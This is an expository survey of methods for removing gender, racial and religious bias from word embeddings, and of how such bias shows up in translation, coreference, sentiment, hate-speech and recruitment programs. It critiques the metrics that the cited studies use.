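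Researchers therefore often use first names, which carry much more than ethnicity. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, took first names from US Social Security records and removed those with other common meanings, such as "May" and "Virginia". They sorted the word2vec vectors of the rest into 12 clusters without using any labels, then checked who has the names in each cluster. These are six of the clusters:

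| Some of the names | Female | Average birth year | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Janice, Jeanette, Lenna | 98% | 1968 | 8% | 4% | 3% | 84% |
| Kayla, Carsyn, Aislynn | 78% | 1993 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| Marquisha, Latisha, Takiyah | 89% | 1978 | 48% | 3% | 1% | 47% |
| Dashaun, Jamell, Davonta | 5% | 1984 | 32% | 5% | 3% | 59% |
| Miguel, Deisy, Yareli | 56% | 1986 | 2% | 70% | 8% | 21% |
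| Kamal, Maryam, Rohan | 65% | 1991 | 7% | 4% | 32% | 56% |

The first two clusters differ mainly in age. The two with the most Black names differ in gender, and neither has a Black majority. Words associated with the last cluster include "rupees" and "cricketer", so its vectors probably reflect news from South Asia more than anything about Asian Americans. No cluster of first names represented Asian Americans, but one cluster of surnames did. Names also vary with social class, which these records don't include. A difference between two lists of names may therefore partly reflect age, country or class.

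*What's in a Name?* (2019) found similar clusters with full names from online biographies. The vectors still separated names by race and gender when a single vector represented both the first and last name.

### Three or more groups

Manzini and colleagues extended hard debiasing to any number of groups. They replaced each word pair with a set of words, one per group, such as "church", "mosque" and "synagogue". For each set, they subtracted the average vector from each word's vector, then ran principal component analysis on the results from all the sets together. The first few components form the bias subspace, and neutralizing a word means subtracting its projection onto each of them.

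The equalize step again gives all the words in a set the same part outside the subspace, ν = μ − μ_B. Here μ is the average of the set, and the subscript B marks the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. Each word w in the set becomes

w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) (w_B − μ_B) / ‖w_B − μ_B‖

With three groups, the subspace needs at least two dimensions. Suppose it has only one, with "church" at 0.3, "synagogue" at 0.1 and "mosque" at −0.4. The average is 0, and the fraction in the formula reduces each position to a plus or minus sign, so "church" and "synagogue" get identical vectors. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that with several dimensions, the size of a word's component shows how biased it is but not towards which group, whereas for gender the sign shows the direction.

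Their measure of success is the average cosine distance, 1 − cos(t, a), between group words t and words a that should have nothing to do with the groups, such as "violent" and "liberal". They call it mean average cosine similarity (MAC), although it is a distance, and its ideal value is 1. These are the results for their Reddit vectors:

| Characteristic | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
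| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six changes were statistically significant, though the one for race after hard debiasing only modestly so (p = 0.03).

The measure is seriously flawed because it never compares one group with another. If "violent" has a cosine of 0.4 with "mosque" and −0.2 with both "church" and "synagogue", the average is 0 and MAC gives a perfect score of 1. If all three cosines are 0.1, the groups are equal but the score is only 0.9. The stereotype consists of differences between the words in a set, and averaging over the set cancels them.

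Manzini and colleagues also tested the vectors on three language tasks, using sentences with at least one affected word. After hard debiasing, the F-score for labelling parts of speech fell by 1.0 points for gender, 1.2 for race and 3.5 for religion. The scores for recognizing names and for dividing sentences into phrases appeared to rise, but the reported gains for religion are impossible, because adding 0.0103 to the starting score of 0.9971 exceeds the maximum F-score of 1. Manzini and colleagues consider many of the changes statistically questionable.

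### Two measures that disagree

In *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness*, Schlender and Spanakis (2020) compared three methods of removing religious bias. The first was multiclass hard debiasing. The second, Conceptor debiasing, shrinks the directions along which a list of group words varies most, without removing them entirely. The third, SoftWEAT, moves each group's words and their neighbours away from the ideas they are associated with according to WEAT. The table shows the WEAT score and the distance of MAC from its ideal value of 1. Lower is better for both. The ConceptNet vectors are built partly from a database of general knowledge.

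| Vectors and measure | Before | Hard debiasing | Conceptor | SoftWEAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word2vec, WEAT | 0.395 | 0.001 | 0.171 | 0.316 |
| GloVe, WEAT | 0.676 | 0.038 | 0.063 | 0.410 |
| ConceptNet, WEAT | 0.767 | 0.004 | 0.303 | 0.836 |
| Word2vec, MAC | 0.118 | 0.110 | 0.004 | 0.078 |
| GloVe, MAC | 0.168 | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.119 |
| ConceptNet, MAC | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

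Schlender and Spanakis recommend Conceptor debiasing because it did well on every measure, and they suggest that hard debiasing's poor MAC scores may reflect remaining bias. The flaw in MAC is a simpler explanation. Before any debiasing, ConceptNet had the worst WEAT score but a nearly perfect MAC score, which makes sense if MAC overlooks differences between religions.

The near-zero WEAT scores after hard debiasing are also weak evidence, since the equalize step is designed to produce them. The third measure used a classifier trained on positive and negative words and applied it to words for each of three religions. Before debiasing, Islamic terms in word2vec were the most likely of the three to be classified as negative. After Conceptor debiasing they were the least likely, so the method had reversed the order of the religions instead of making them equal.

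Schlender and Spanakis also scored individual analogies in Google's vectors with the 2016 formula, treating any score above 0.15 as evidence of a stereotype. "Black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police", which Manzini and colleagues had printed the wrong way round, scored only 0.07, while "Christian is to judgemental as Muslim is to terrorist" scored 0.25. But "Christian is to conservative as Muslim is to liberal" also exceeded the threshold, at 0.18.

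### Directions from first names

In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips normally compute the bias direction from gendered word pairs, but they also show how to compute it from first names instead. They take the difference between the average vectors of ten common women's names and ten common men's names. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the one from word pairs. Whichever direction they use, they project it out of every word vector, with no list of exceptions and no equalize step.

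Their comparison with hard debiasing covers only gender. One of their measures, the Embedding Coherence Test, is the correlation between two rankings of professions, one by similarity to the average female word and the other by similarity to the average male word. Another, the Embedding Quality Test, uses questions such as "man is to woman as doctor is to what?" and counts how often the answer is a plural or synonym of "doctor".

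| Measure | Original | Hard debiasing | Projection, word pairs | Projection, names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence, tested with gendered words | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.996 | 0.943 |
| Coherence, tested with names | 0.832 | 0.968 | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| Quality (unbiased analogies) | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.283 | 0.291 |
| WEAT, career and family | 1.623 | 1.221 | 1.233 | 1.219 |
| Human similarity ratings | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.627 | 0.629 |

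Dev and Phillips conclude that simple projection works better than hard debiasing, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Projecting out the difference between two averages makes the averages identical, so the 0.999 follows from the method if the test used the same names that were averaged. When each projection was tested on the other kind of word, one scored higher than hard debiasing (0.943 against 0.917) and the other scored lower (0.935 against 0.968). The WEAT scores are practically equal.

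Hard debiasing also reduced agreement with human similarity ratings far more in Dev and Phillips's tests than in 2016, when it caused almost no loss. The formula they print for the equalize step differs from the original, so they may have tested a slightly different method.

To test projection on ethnicity and age, they used half the names in each group to find the direction and the other half to run WEAT with positive and negative words, averaging over three such splits. Projection reduced the score for African American and European American names from 1.80 to 0.43, and for Hispanic and European American names from 1.46 to 0.48. For names typical of younger and older people, the score fell only from 0.92 to 0.70.

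The test names were not used in the removal, so this result is better evidence than most of the scores above. But rare names tend to lie close to negative words regardless of what people write about those who have them, and the two lists of names probably differ in frequency. The projection may have removed some of that frequency effect along with the prejudice. Dev and Phillips did not test hard debiasing on ethnicity or measure how much the ethnic projections reduced the general quality of the vectors.

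### Several characteristics at once

Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020) developed SoftWEAT in *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* and applied it to gender, race and religion together. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how far the group words move. At full strength, the average WEAT effect size in word2vec fell from 0.56 to 0.16 for race and from 0.47 to 0.20 for religion.

Moving words further doesn't always help. In fastText, the score for religion fell from 0.60 to 0.21 at λ = 0.4 but rose again to 0.42 at λ = 1. Popović and colleagues explain that moving a group away from one idea can bring it closer to another. For example, moving "male" away from "science" could bring it closer to "aggressive".

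The stricter method, HardWEAT, spaces the group words evenly so that all the WEAT scores become zero. This randomizes how the group words relate to each other. In GloVe, HardWEAT reduced agreement with one set of human similarity ratings from 76.0 to 63.4, while SoftWEAT at full strength reduced it to 71.4.

### Warmth and competence

Another approach finds the directions to remove without using group words. It draws on the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology that describes stereotypes by how warm and how competent people consider a group to be. Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, computed directions from 15 pairs of words for warmth, such as "sociable" and "unsociable", and 15 for competence, such as "able" and "unable". The same directions can be used for any group. The researchers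 could not run hard debiasing for race or age, because there were no sets of equivalent words to equalize.

They compared these directions with ones computed from each group's own words. The table gives results for the coherence test on professions, where 1 is ideal:

| Characteristic | Original | Linear projection, group words | Linear projection, warmth and competence | Partial projection, group words | Partial projection, warmth and competence |
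| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Race | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Partial projection, also from Dev and Phillips, looks like a great success. Its formula is

w′ = μ + r(w) + β f(‖r(w)‖) v

Here v is the bias direction, r(w) is the part of the word vector w at right angles to v, and μ is the average of the words that defined v. β measures how far w lies from μ along v, and the factor f sets how much of this distance to keep.

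Partial projection keeps some of the bias component, so it removes less than linear projection, and greater removal can't explain its much higher scores. The likelier reason is that the formula adds the same vector, μ, to every word, which tends to make the word vectors more alike. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have a cosine of 0, but adding to each a third vector of length 1, at right angles to both, raises their cosine to 0.5. If the averages for two groups become more alike, their rankings of professions will agree more closely, whichever direction one removes.

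The loss of quality fits this explanation. Partial projection with warmth and competence reduced accuracy on a standard set of analogies from 39 to 29 percent, and agreement with one set of similarity ratings from 0.50 to 0.33. Removing two of 300 dimensions should do much less damage. Omrani and colleagues point out that using the group words for gender, race and age together lowered these scores further, to 25 percent and 0.27. But the linear projection results are probably a better guide to how much bias these directions contain, and linear projection improved the score for race only from 0.69 to 0.74.

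Warmth and competence are also useful parts of a word's meaning. Removing them from the whole vocabulary should make "friendly" harder to distinguish from "hostile", which could matter for a program that classifies product reviews. Omrani and colleagues did not test such a program.

### Combined identities

Some stereotypes apply only to a combination of groups. Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, give the example of "hair weaves", which people associate with African American women but not with African Americans or women in general. They build a separate subspace for such combined stereotypes from the directions of the individual stereotypes.

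In January 2026, Kocadag and colleagues extended the warmth and competence method to combinations of gender and race. They paired each gender term with each race term to get more than 1,600 combinations. They represented each combination by adding the two vectors or joining them end to end, then applied linear projection, partial projection and plain subtraction to word2vec, GloVe and ConceptNet.

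Addition can't represent a stereotype like "hair weaves". If g is the vector for a gender term, r the vector for a race term and u the warmth direction, then

(g + r) · u = g · u + r · u

The warmth of the combination is just the sum of the two separate values. Linear projection also gives the same result whether one projects the vectors before or after adding them, so this version of the method does nothing new. Subtraction is even weaker, because it takes the same vector away from every word and so leaves the difference between any two words unchanged.

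Kocadag and colleagues also changed the coherence test to compare how the combinations rank by similarity to warmth and competence words before and after debiasing. The scores were at least 0.998 for every set of vectors and every method, which they interpret as preserved meaning. But the combinations ranked highest on warmth and competence before debiasing therefore still ranked highest afterwards, so the scores are little evidence that the stereotypes have gone.

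For the quality test, they paired combinations at random, because writing meaningful pairs for so many would have taken too long. These are the average shares of expected answers after debiasing:

| Vectors | Race alone | Gender alone | Gender and race combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word2vec | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| GloVe | 19.0% | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| ConceptNet | 13.0% | 10.6% | 12.7% |

Combining the characteristics roughly halved the score in GloVe and barely affected it in ConceptNet. Kocadag and colleagues describe the loss of quality from debiasing as modest, but they give no scores for the original vectors, so readers cannot tell how large it was. They also did not test any program that uses the vectors.

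First names are better for studying combined identities because one name can indicate both race and gender. In Google's original vectors, Swinger and colleagues found separate clusters for names common among Black women and Black men. In the hard-debiased copy that Bolukbasi and colleagues published, the largest concentration of Black names was in a cluster that was 49 percent female and 49 percent Black. That cluster was still associated with "aggravated robbery" and "felonious assault", so the racial stereotype remained after gender debiasing.

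### Surviving clusters

Researchers have tested much less for race than for gender. Manzini and colleagues did repeat the neighbour test from *Lipstick on a Pig*, but printed figures only for religion. The table gives the correlation between a profession's original lean towards a religion and the number of its 100 nearest neighbours that had leaned the same way, after removing subspaces of different sizes:

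| Religion word | Original | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jew | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.718 | 0.736 |
| Christian | 0.925 | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| Muslim | 0.858 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.712 |

Most of the pattern survived debiasing, much as it did for gender. Removing a third dimension made almost no difference. Some of the remaining correlation may be harmless, because religious professions will stay close to other religious words.

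The nearest equivalent for ethnicity is the classifier test in the Financial Conduct Authority's pilot. It recovered most of the original leans but can't show how much of what remained was stereotype. Recent work on fixed vectors, such as the 2026 study by Kresin and colleagues, still often covers only gender. Dev and Phillips's test with held-out names remains the best evidence that debiasing can weaken an ethnic stereotype. Running the neighbour and classifier tests on the same vectors would be a useful next step.

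## Checking the programs that use the vectors

Word vectors affect people through the programs that use them. If the vector for "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", the harm comes when a program mistranslates a sentence or ranks an applicant too low. WEAT and direct bias are intrinsic measures, which are calculated from the vectors alone. Extrinsic measures assess how a finished program treats different groups.

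### How an extrinsic measure works

Most extrinsic measures compare error rates. Suppose 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men apply for a job, and a program accepts 60 of the women and 75 of the men. Its true positive rate, also called recall, is 0.60 for women and 0.75 for men, so the gap is 0.15. In symbols, with Y for the correct answer and Ŷ for the program's answer:

gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, woman) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, man) |

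A gap of zero is called equality of opportunity. One can also compare precision, the share of accepted people who are qualified. If the program also accepts 20 unqualified women and 5 unqualified men, its precision is 60/80 = 0.75 for women and 75/80 = 0.94 for men.

Which errors matter depends on the program. A hiring program does most harm when it rejects qualified people. In hate speech detection, false alarms and missed cases both do harm, as Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. False alarms censor harmless posts, more often those written in African American English, and missed cases leave abuse online.

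### Pronouns in translation

Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". In 2016, Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried this with the 50 occupations they had compared with official statistics. The program used "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter, and an occupation's gender association in the GloVe vectors almost perfectly predicted the pronoun.

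This is good evidence that Google Translate had the same stereotypes as the GloVe vectors, but not that the vectors caused them. Nothing suggests that the program used these vectors. More likely, both were trained on similar text, in which case debiasing the vectors would not have changed the translations.

Google dealt with the problem by changing the output. According to *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020), the program began offering both a feminine and a masculine translation in December 2018. The first version produced the two separately and failed to show both for up to 40 percent of eligible queries, often because they differed in more than gender. The 2020 version translates once and checks whether the translation specifies a gender that the source doesn't. If so, a second model rewrites the sentence with the other gender, and a final check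 confirms that nothing else has changed. For Turkish, the 2020 version reduced unwarranted choices of gender by 95 percent, compared with 60 percent for the first version.

Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, still found problems when they tested translation into English from Turkish and five other languages without gendered pronouns. In sentences about leadership and professional success, Google Translate and GPT-4, a language model from 2023, chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones. They then trained an open translation model, mBART-50, on their own examples, and it reached 87.6 percent accuracy on their test, compared with 35.4 percent for GPT-4. That comparison overstates the trained model's advantage, because the reference translations use "one" for a person of unknown gender, as in "One is helpful and kind", and the model had learned this unusual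 convention in training.

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports a somewhat different pattern for Basque. Every system tested preferred masculine forms for gender-neutral occupations, often even for "receptionist" and "housekeeper", although "nurse" was an exception. A system following the stereotype would make "receptionist" feminine, so these systems seem to default to the masculine. Removing the association between "receptionist" and women would not correct that, and might make it worse.

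### A sentiment program and people's names

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also described a deliberately simple sentiment program. It scores each word by its closeness to positive and negative words, then adds up the scores. If two film reviews differ only in an actor's name, everything else cancels:

score(review 1) − score(review 2) = s(name 1) − s(name 2)

European American names are closer to pleasant words in the GloVe vectors than African American names are, so a program that uses the vectors to score reviews would tend to score a review with a European American name higher than the same review with an African American name. This is a thought experiment that follows arithmetically from the earlier results on names. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues did not test a real program.

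Robyn Speer built a similar program for the ConceptNet tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. The tutorial trains a classifier on the vectors of known positive and negative words, then uses it to score sentences. *What we learn from AI's biases* (Loukides, 2018) reports that the classifier gave "Let's go get Mexican food" a much lower score than "Let's go get Italian food".

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018) tested 219 systems from a research competition on 8,640 specially written sentences. More than 75 percent tended to score emotions as more intense in sentences about one gender or race. This was more common for race than for gender, and in some systems the difference in scores reached 0.34. The tests covered complete systems, so they can't separate the effect of the vectors from that of the training examples.

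### Working out whom a pronoun refers to

Coreference resolution means working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician. If "he" is changed to "she", the pronoun still refers to the physician, but a program that relies on stereotypes may link it to the secretary.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a test set of 3,160 sentences of this kind. It covers 40 occupations, and US labour statistics determine which gender is stereotypical for each. Some sentences, like the one above, require knowledge of the world. Others have a grammatical clue, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient."

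"Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods" tested three programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their average F-score was 21.1 points higher when the pronoun fitted the gender stereotype for the person's job. The gap was largest in the oldest type of program, which uses hand-written rules and lists of gender statistics instead of word vectors. So a program can be strongly biased without using word vectors.

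The newest of the three was a neural network that used GloVe. Zhao and colleagues retrained it with hard-debiased vectors, and also with a second copy of the training text in which they had swapped the genders. In the original text, more than 80 percent of the people referred to with gendered pronouns were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. For all the retrained versions, the researchers replaced people's names with codes such as "E1".

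| Version | Fits stereotype | Against stereotype | Gap | Gap with grammatical clue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names replaced | 73.5 | 51.2 | 22.3 | 16.1 |
| Names replaced, debiased vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Names replaced, swapped text added | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three changes | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

(The first three columns of figures are for sentences that require knowledge of the world. The paper prints 21.3 for the gap in the second row, but the scores differ by 22.3.)

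Debiased vectors removed about two thirds of the gap that was left after replacing the names, and swapped text removed about three quarters. With all three changes, the remaining gaps were no longer statistically significant, and the F-score on ordinary text fell only from 67.7 to 66.3. But the program's average WinoBias score stayed about the same, because it lost about as much on stereotypical sentences as it gained on the others.

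This is the best result for hard debiasing in a complete program. The same kind of vectors barely helped in Dawkins's test because that test involved different associations. In WinoBias, the program has to connect "she" or "he" with an occupation, and hard debiasing removes that link. Dawkins's sentences had no gendered words, so the program could only use associations between neutral words, most of which survive debiasing.

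WinoBias is also harder than ordinary text. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary documents, the neural program's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, presumably because other clues usually determine the answer. They caution that a program can pass WinoBias and still be biased.

### When debiasing makes gender easier to read

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) found a case where hard debiasing made a program less fair. They trained a neural network to identify a person's occupation from a biography, using GloVe vectors and the biographies later used to test LEACE. For each of the 28 occupations, they calculated the gap in true positive rates between women and men, then averaged the gaps. They also trained a separate classifier to predict gender from the network's internal summary of each biography.

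| Version | Accuracy on occupations | Average gap | Accuracy on gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strongly debiased GloVe | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing increased the gap by almost a third (the paper's text gives 20 percent). Prost and colleagues explain this using the average gender lean of the words in each biography. About 95 percent of the words are neutral, but their lean varies widely between biographies. The average was −0.138 for women's biographies and −0.166 for men's, where negative means male, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The gender-specific words alone separated the groups clearly.

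A hypothetical 100-word biography of a woman contains five gender-specific words. If each leans 0.3 towards "she", together they raise the average by 5 × 0.3 / 100 = 0.015. The neutral words might contribute anything from −0.20 to −0.10, depending on the subject, and that variation hides the 0.015. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' contribution to zero. The average is then 0.015 for the woman and −0.015 for a man with a matching biography, so its sign reveals the person's gender.

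Their modified method, strong debiasing, treats every word as neutral, including "she" and "he". It projects the gender direction out of the whole vocabulary and gives both words in each gendered pair the same vector. The network then receives the same input for "she" as for "he". This is much like deleting the gendered words, but the input still shows that the sentence has a pronoun there, which may be why accuracy on occupations hardly fell.

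Both steps are necessary. Projection alone gave a gap of 0.103, worse than ordinary GloVe, and assigning each pair the same vector without projection gave 0.080. After projection, "she" and "he" still differ in other directions, and the network can learn to use those differences.

The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The network reads words in order and learns which ones to focus on, so it doesn't have to average them. It could have looked for "she" in the original vectors too. Accuracy on gender rose by only two points. Prost and colleagues give no margins of error, so the difference between 0.069 and 0.070 is too small to interpret, and the rise to 0.119 needs to be replicated.

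The contrast with WinoBias still makes sense. A coreference program has to use pronouns, and debiased vectors stop it from connecting them with particular jobs. An occupation classifier shouldn't use gender, but most nurses in its training examples are women, so it can relearn the connection from the labels, and clearer gender information makes that easier.

### Whether WEAT predicts a program's bias

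Two programs are too few to tell whether a better score for the vectors generally means a fairer program. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this by making many sets of word2vec and fastText vectors with more or less bias, then training programs on them. They changed the bias in two ways:

- **Before training:** they removed some of the sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or, to increase the bias, some of those that go against it. They removed less than 5 percent of the text.
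- **After training:** they used an algorithm called Attract-Repel to move "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the other way round.

They left out hard debiasing because they expected it to improve WEAT scores without changing how the programs behave. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that words stay in their old clusters after hard debiasing.

The programs did coreference resolution in English, which the researchers tested with WinoBias, and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. For hate speech in English, the researchers labelled 10,000 tweets by whether they targeted men, women or neither. For Spanish, they looked at abuse of women and of migrants. They also had to rewrite the Spanish version of WEAT, because it was a literal translation in which most of the nouns for both science and the arts were grammatically feminine. Words with the same grammatical gender tend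 to have similar vectors, which would have distorted the scores.

No relationship between WEAT and the programs' bias held across all the conditions. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation in coreference with word2vec, which disappeared with fastText. English hate speech showed no overall correlation. For recall, this was because changing the vectors after training gave a moderate positive correlation, while changing the text beforehand gave a moderate negative one. In Spanish, the only positive correlation for either group was for migrants in a small subset of the results, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think it was probably noise.

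The choice of software for training the vectors could reverse a program's bias. With unmodified fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women. With word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower for hate speech against men.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that nobody should use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. That advice is sound, but the title of their paper is too strong, because they did find a correlation for coreference with word2vec. Their WEAT tests also measured how gender is associated with careers, mathematics and science, while WinoBias tests particular occupations such as carpenter and secretary. These are different stereotypes, so a weak correlation between them would not be surprising.

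### The 2024 re-analysis

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with matching words. For coreference, they ran WEAT with the occupations from WinoBias and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked out words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of each group. They also compared tweets that resembled African American English with tweets that resembled white Americans' English. They made 45 sets of vectors, more than twice as many as the earlier study. The table gives the range of correlations with gaps in precision, recall and F-score, for word2vec and fastText together:

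| Program's bias | WEAT with matching words | WEAT with standard words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

When the words match, the earlier result for coreference is reversed, and WEAT predicts very well which vectors will produce a more biased program. For hate speech, WEAT is still almost useless. Katô and Miyao suggest that a tweet containing a hateful word is not necessarily hate speech, so a program's decision depends on more than the associations of single words.

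This correlation is strong evidence that the vectors of particular occupations affect coreference, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank sets of vectors that nobody had altered. Katô and Miyao matched the words they used to change the vectors as well as the words they used to measure them. In the matching condition, they moved the WinoBias occupations towards or away from "he" and "she", so both WEAT and the program's bias changed. In the other condition, they mostly moved words about careers, mathematics and the arts, which was unlikely to affect how a program treats a word like "carpenter".

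A good WEAT score didn't make the programs fair either. When WEAT was zero, an F-score gap of about 0.1 remained on WinoBias, probably because of the training text. Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT as a substitute for testing the programs.

The evidence for language models is also mixed. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), some studies found little connection between intrinsic and extrinsic bias after further training, while others found a stronger one when the model worked from a prompt.

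### Recruitment programs in 2026

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested the older GloVe and fastText vectors and seven newer models on 24,000 artificial résumés. Each résumé has a fair score and a gender-biased one. They trained their programs on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would, then counted how many of the top 100 applicants by fair score were also in each program's top 100.

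They compared two remedies. One was to delete names, pronouns and titles from the text. The other, adversarial training, adds a part to the network that tries to predict gender, and adjusts the rest of the network so that this part fails. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people, out of 49 men and 51 women:

| Version | GloVe, men | GloVe, women | OpenAI's larger model, men | OpenAI's larger model, women |
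| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 48 | 18 | 47 | 24 |
| Adversarial training | 42 | 34 | 47 | 29 |
| Gendered words deleted | 40 | 31 | 42 | 36 |
| Both | 43 | 36 | 41 | 37 |

Without a remedy, the GloVe program missed 33 of the 51 best women but only one of the best men. Most of this gap probably comes from the biased scores, since all nine kinds of vectors produced a large one. The vectors contribute by letting the program identify which applicants are women. A classifier using GloVe identified an applicant's gender correctly 97.6 percent of the time before the deletions and 75.7 percent after. For OpenAI's model, the figures were 99.5 and 80.2 percent.

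Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that deleting words works better than adversarial training. That holds for most of the models. With GloVe, adversarial training found three more of the women, but that difference could easily be chance. They did not test debiased vectors, and they acknowledge that the clues to gender in real résumés are less predictable.

The other 2026 audit of recruitment, *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, measures how similar women's and men's biographies look within each profession rather than whom a program recommends. Its most useful lesson comes from a statistical error. A first analysis treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent, although they came from only a few thousand people, and so found a difference of 0.0046 between two models to be overwhelmingly significant. Comparing the 28 professions instead avoids this error. One larger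 difference also shrank or reversed when the audit centred the vectors, so similarity scores can't replace error rates here.

### What to measure, in which program and for whom

| Program | People it may harm | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | People whose gender the source leaves open | How often the output picks a gender, and which one for each occupation |
| Coreference | People in jobs where the other gender is more common | Difference in F-score between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that don't |
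| Sentiment analysis | People and places named in the text | Change in score when only the name changes |
| Hate speech detection | Writers of harmless posts, and targets of abuse | False alarms by the writer's dialect, and missed cases by the group under attack |
| Résumé sorting | Qualified applicants | True positive rate for each group within each occupation |

True positive rates are imprecise for small groups. If a program finds 31 of 51 qualified women, its true positive rate is 61 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. In the biographies that Prost and colleagues used, the smallest combination of gender and occupation has 136 people. Only about 20 of them would be in the test data, so each person would change the rate by about five points. Averaging the sizes of the gaps between men's and women's rates also makes a program look worse than it is, because random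 errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

The answers counted as correct in the test can be biased too. If an employer tests a program against past hiring decisions, a woman the employer wrongly rejected counts as unqualified, and the program can reject her again without widening the gap. Someone therefore needs to reassess at least a sample of the applicants without seeing the earlier decisions.

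The way to test whether debiased vectors help is to train the same program several times with the original vectors and several times with the debiased ones, changing nothing else. A third version with the gendered words deleted from the text is an easy comparison to add, and it did better than hard debiasing in the biographies.

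## Choosing between removing stereotypes and controlling their use

Hard debiasing and most of its successors change the vectors before any program uses them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who introduced WEAT in their 2016 draft, wanted instead to leave the stereotypes in the vectors, where people can study them, and to control what programs do with them. The draft presents this view under the heading "Awareness is better than blindness".

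### The argument for awareness

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "bias" as machine learning researchers often do, for any prior information that a system brings to a new case. They call a bias a prejudice only if it does harm. Their argument has four steps:

1. Stereotypes are part of learned meaning. Vectors pick up the link between nurses and women in the same way as the link between flowers and pleasantness. Only its consequences show that an association is a prejudice, so no algorithm can sort the harmful ones from the rest.
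2. What counts as prejudice changes over time and differs between cultures. In tests of people and of word vectors, mental illness carries more stigma than physical illness. Is that a prejudice, and who decides whether to correct it?
3. Some tasks need the associations. A program that judges job applicants should not link occupations with gender, but one that reads historical job advertisements to estimate who did the work needs exactly that link.
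4. An AI system perceives the world and then acts on it. Debiasing gives it an incomplete picture of the world, when the thing to correct is how it acts.

They call debiasing "fairness through blindness". They accept that it has a place, but warn that prejudice can return through proxies, meaning other information that is correlated with gender or race.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues model their alternative on people, who may associate women with the home and still follow an explicit rule that gender doesn't determine anyone's role. They suggest that machines may need similar rules, stored separately from what they learn from text. They had no algorithm for this and called for a long-term research programme with cognitive scientists and ethicists. In the meantime, they recommended training on text with as little prejudice as possible. That advice fits badly with the rest of their argument,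 because selecting the text also gives a system an incomplete picture of how people write.

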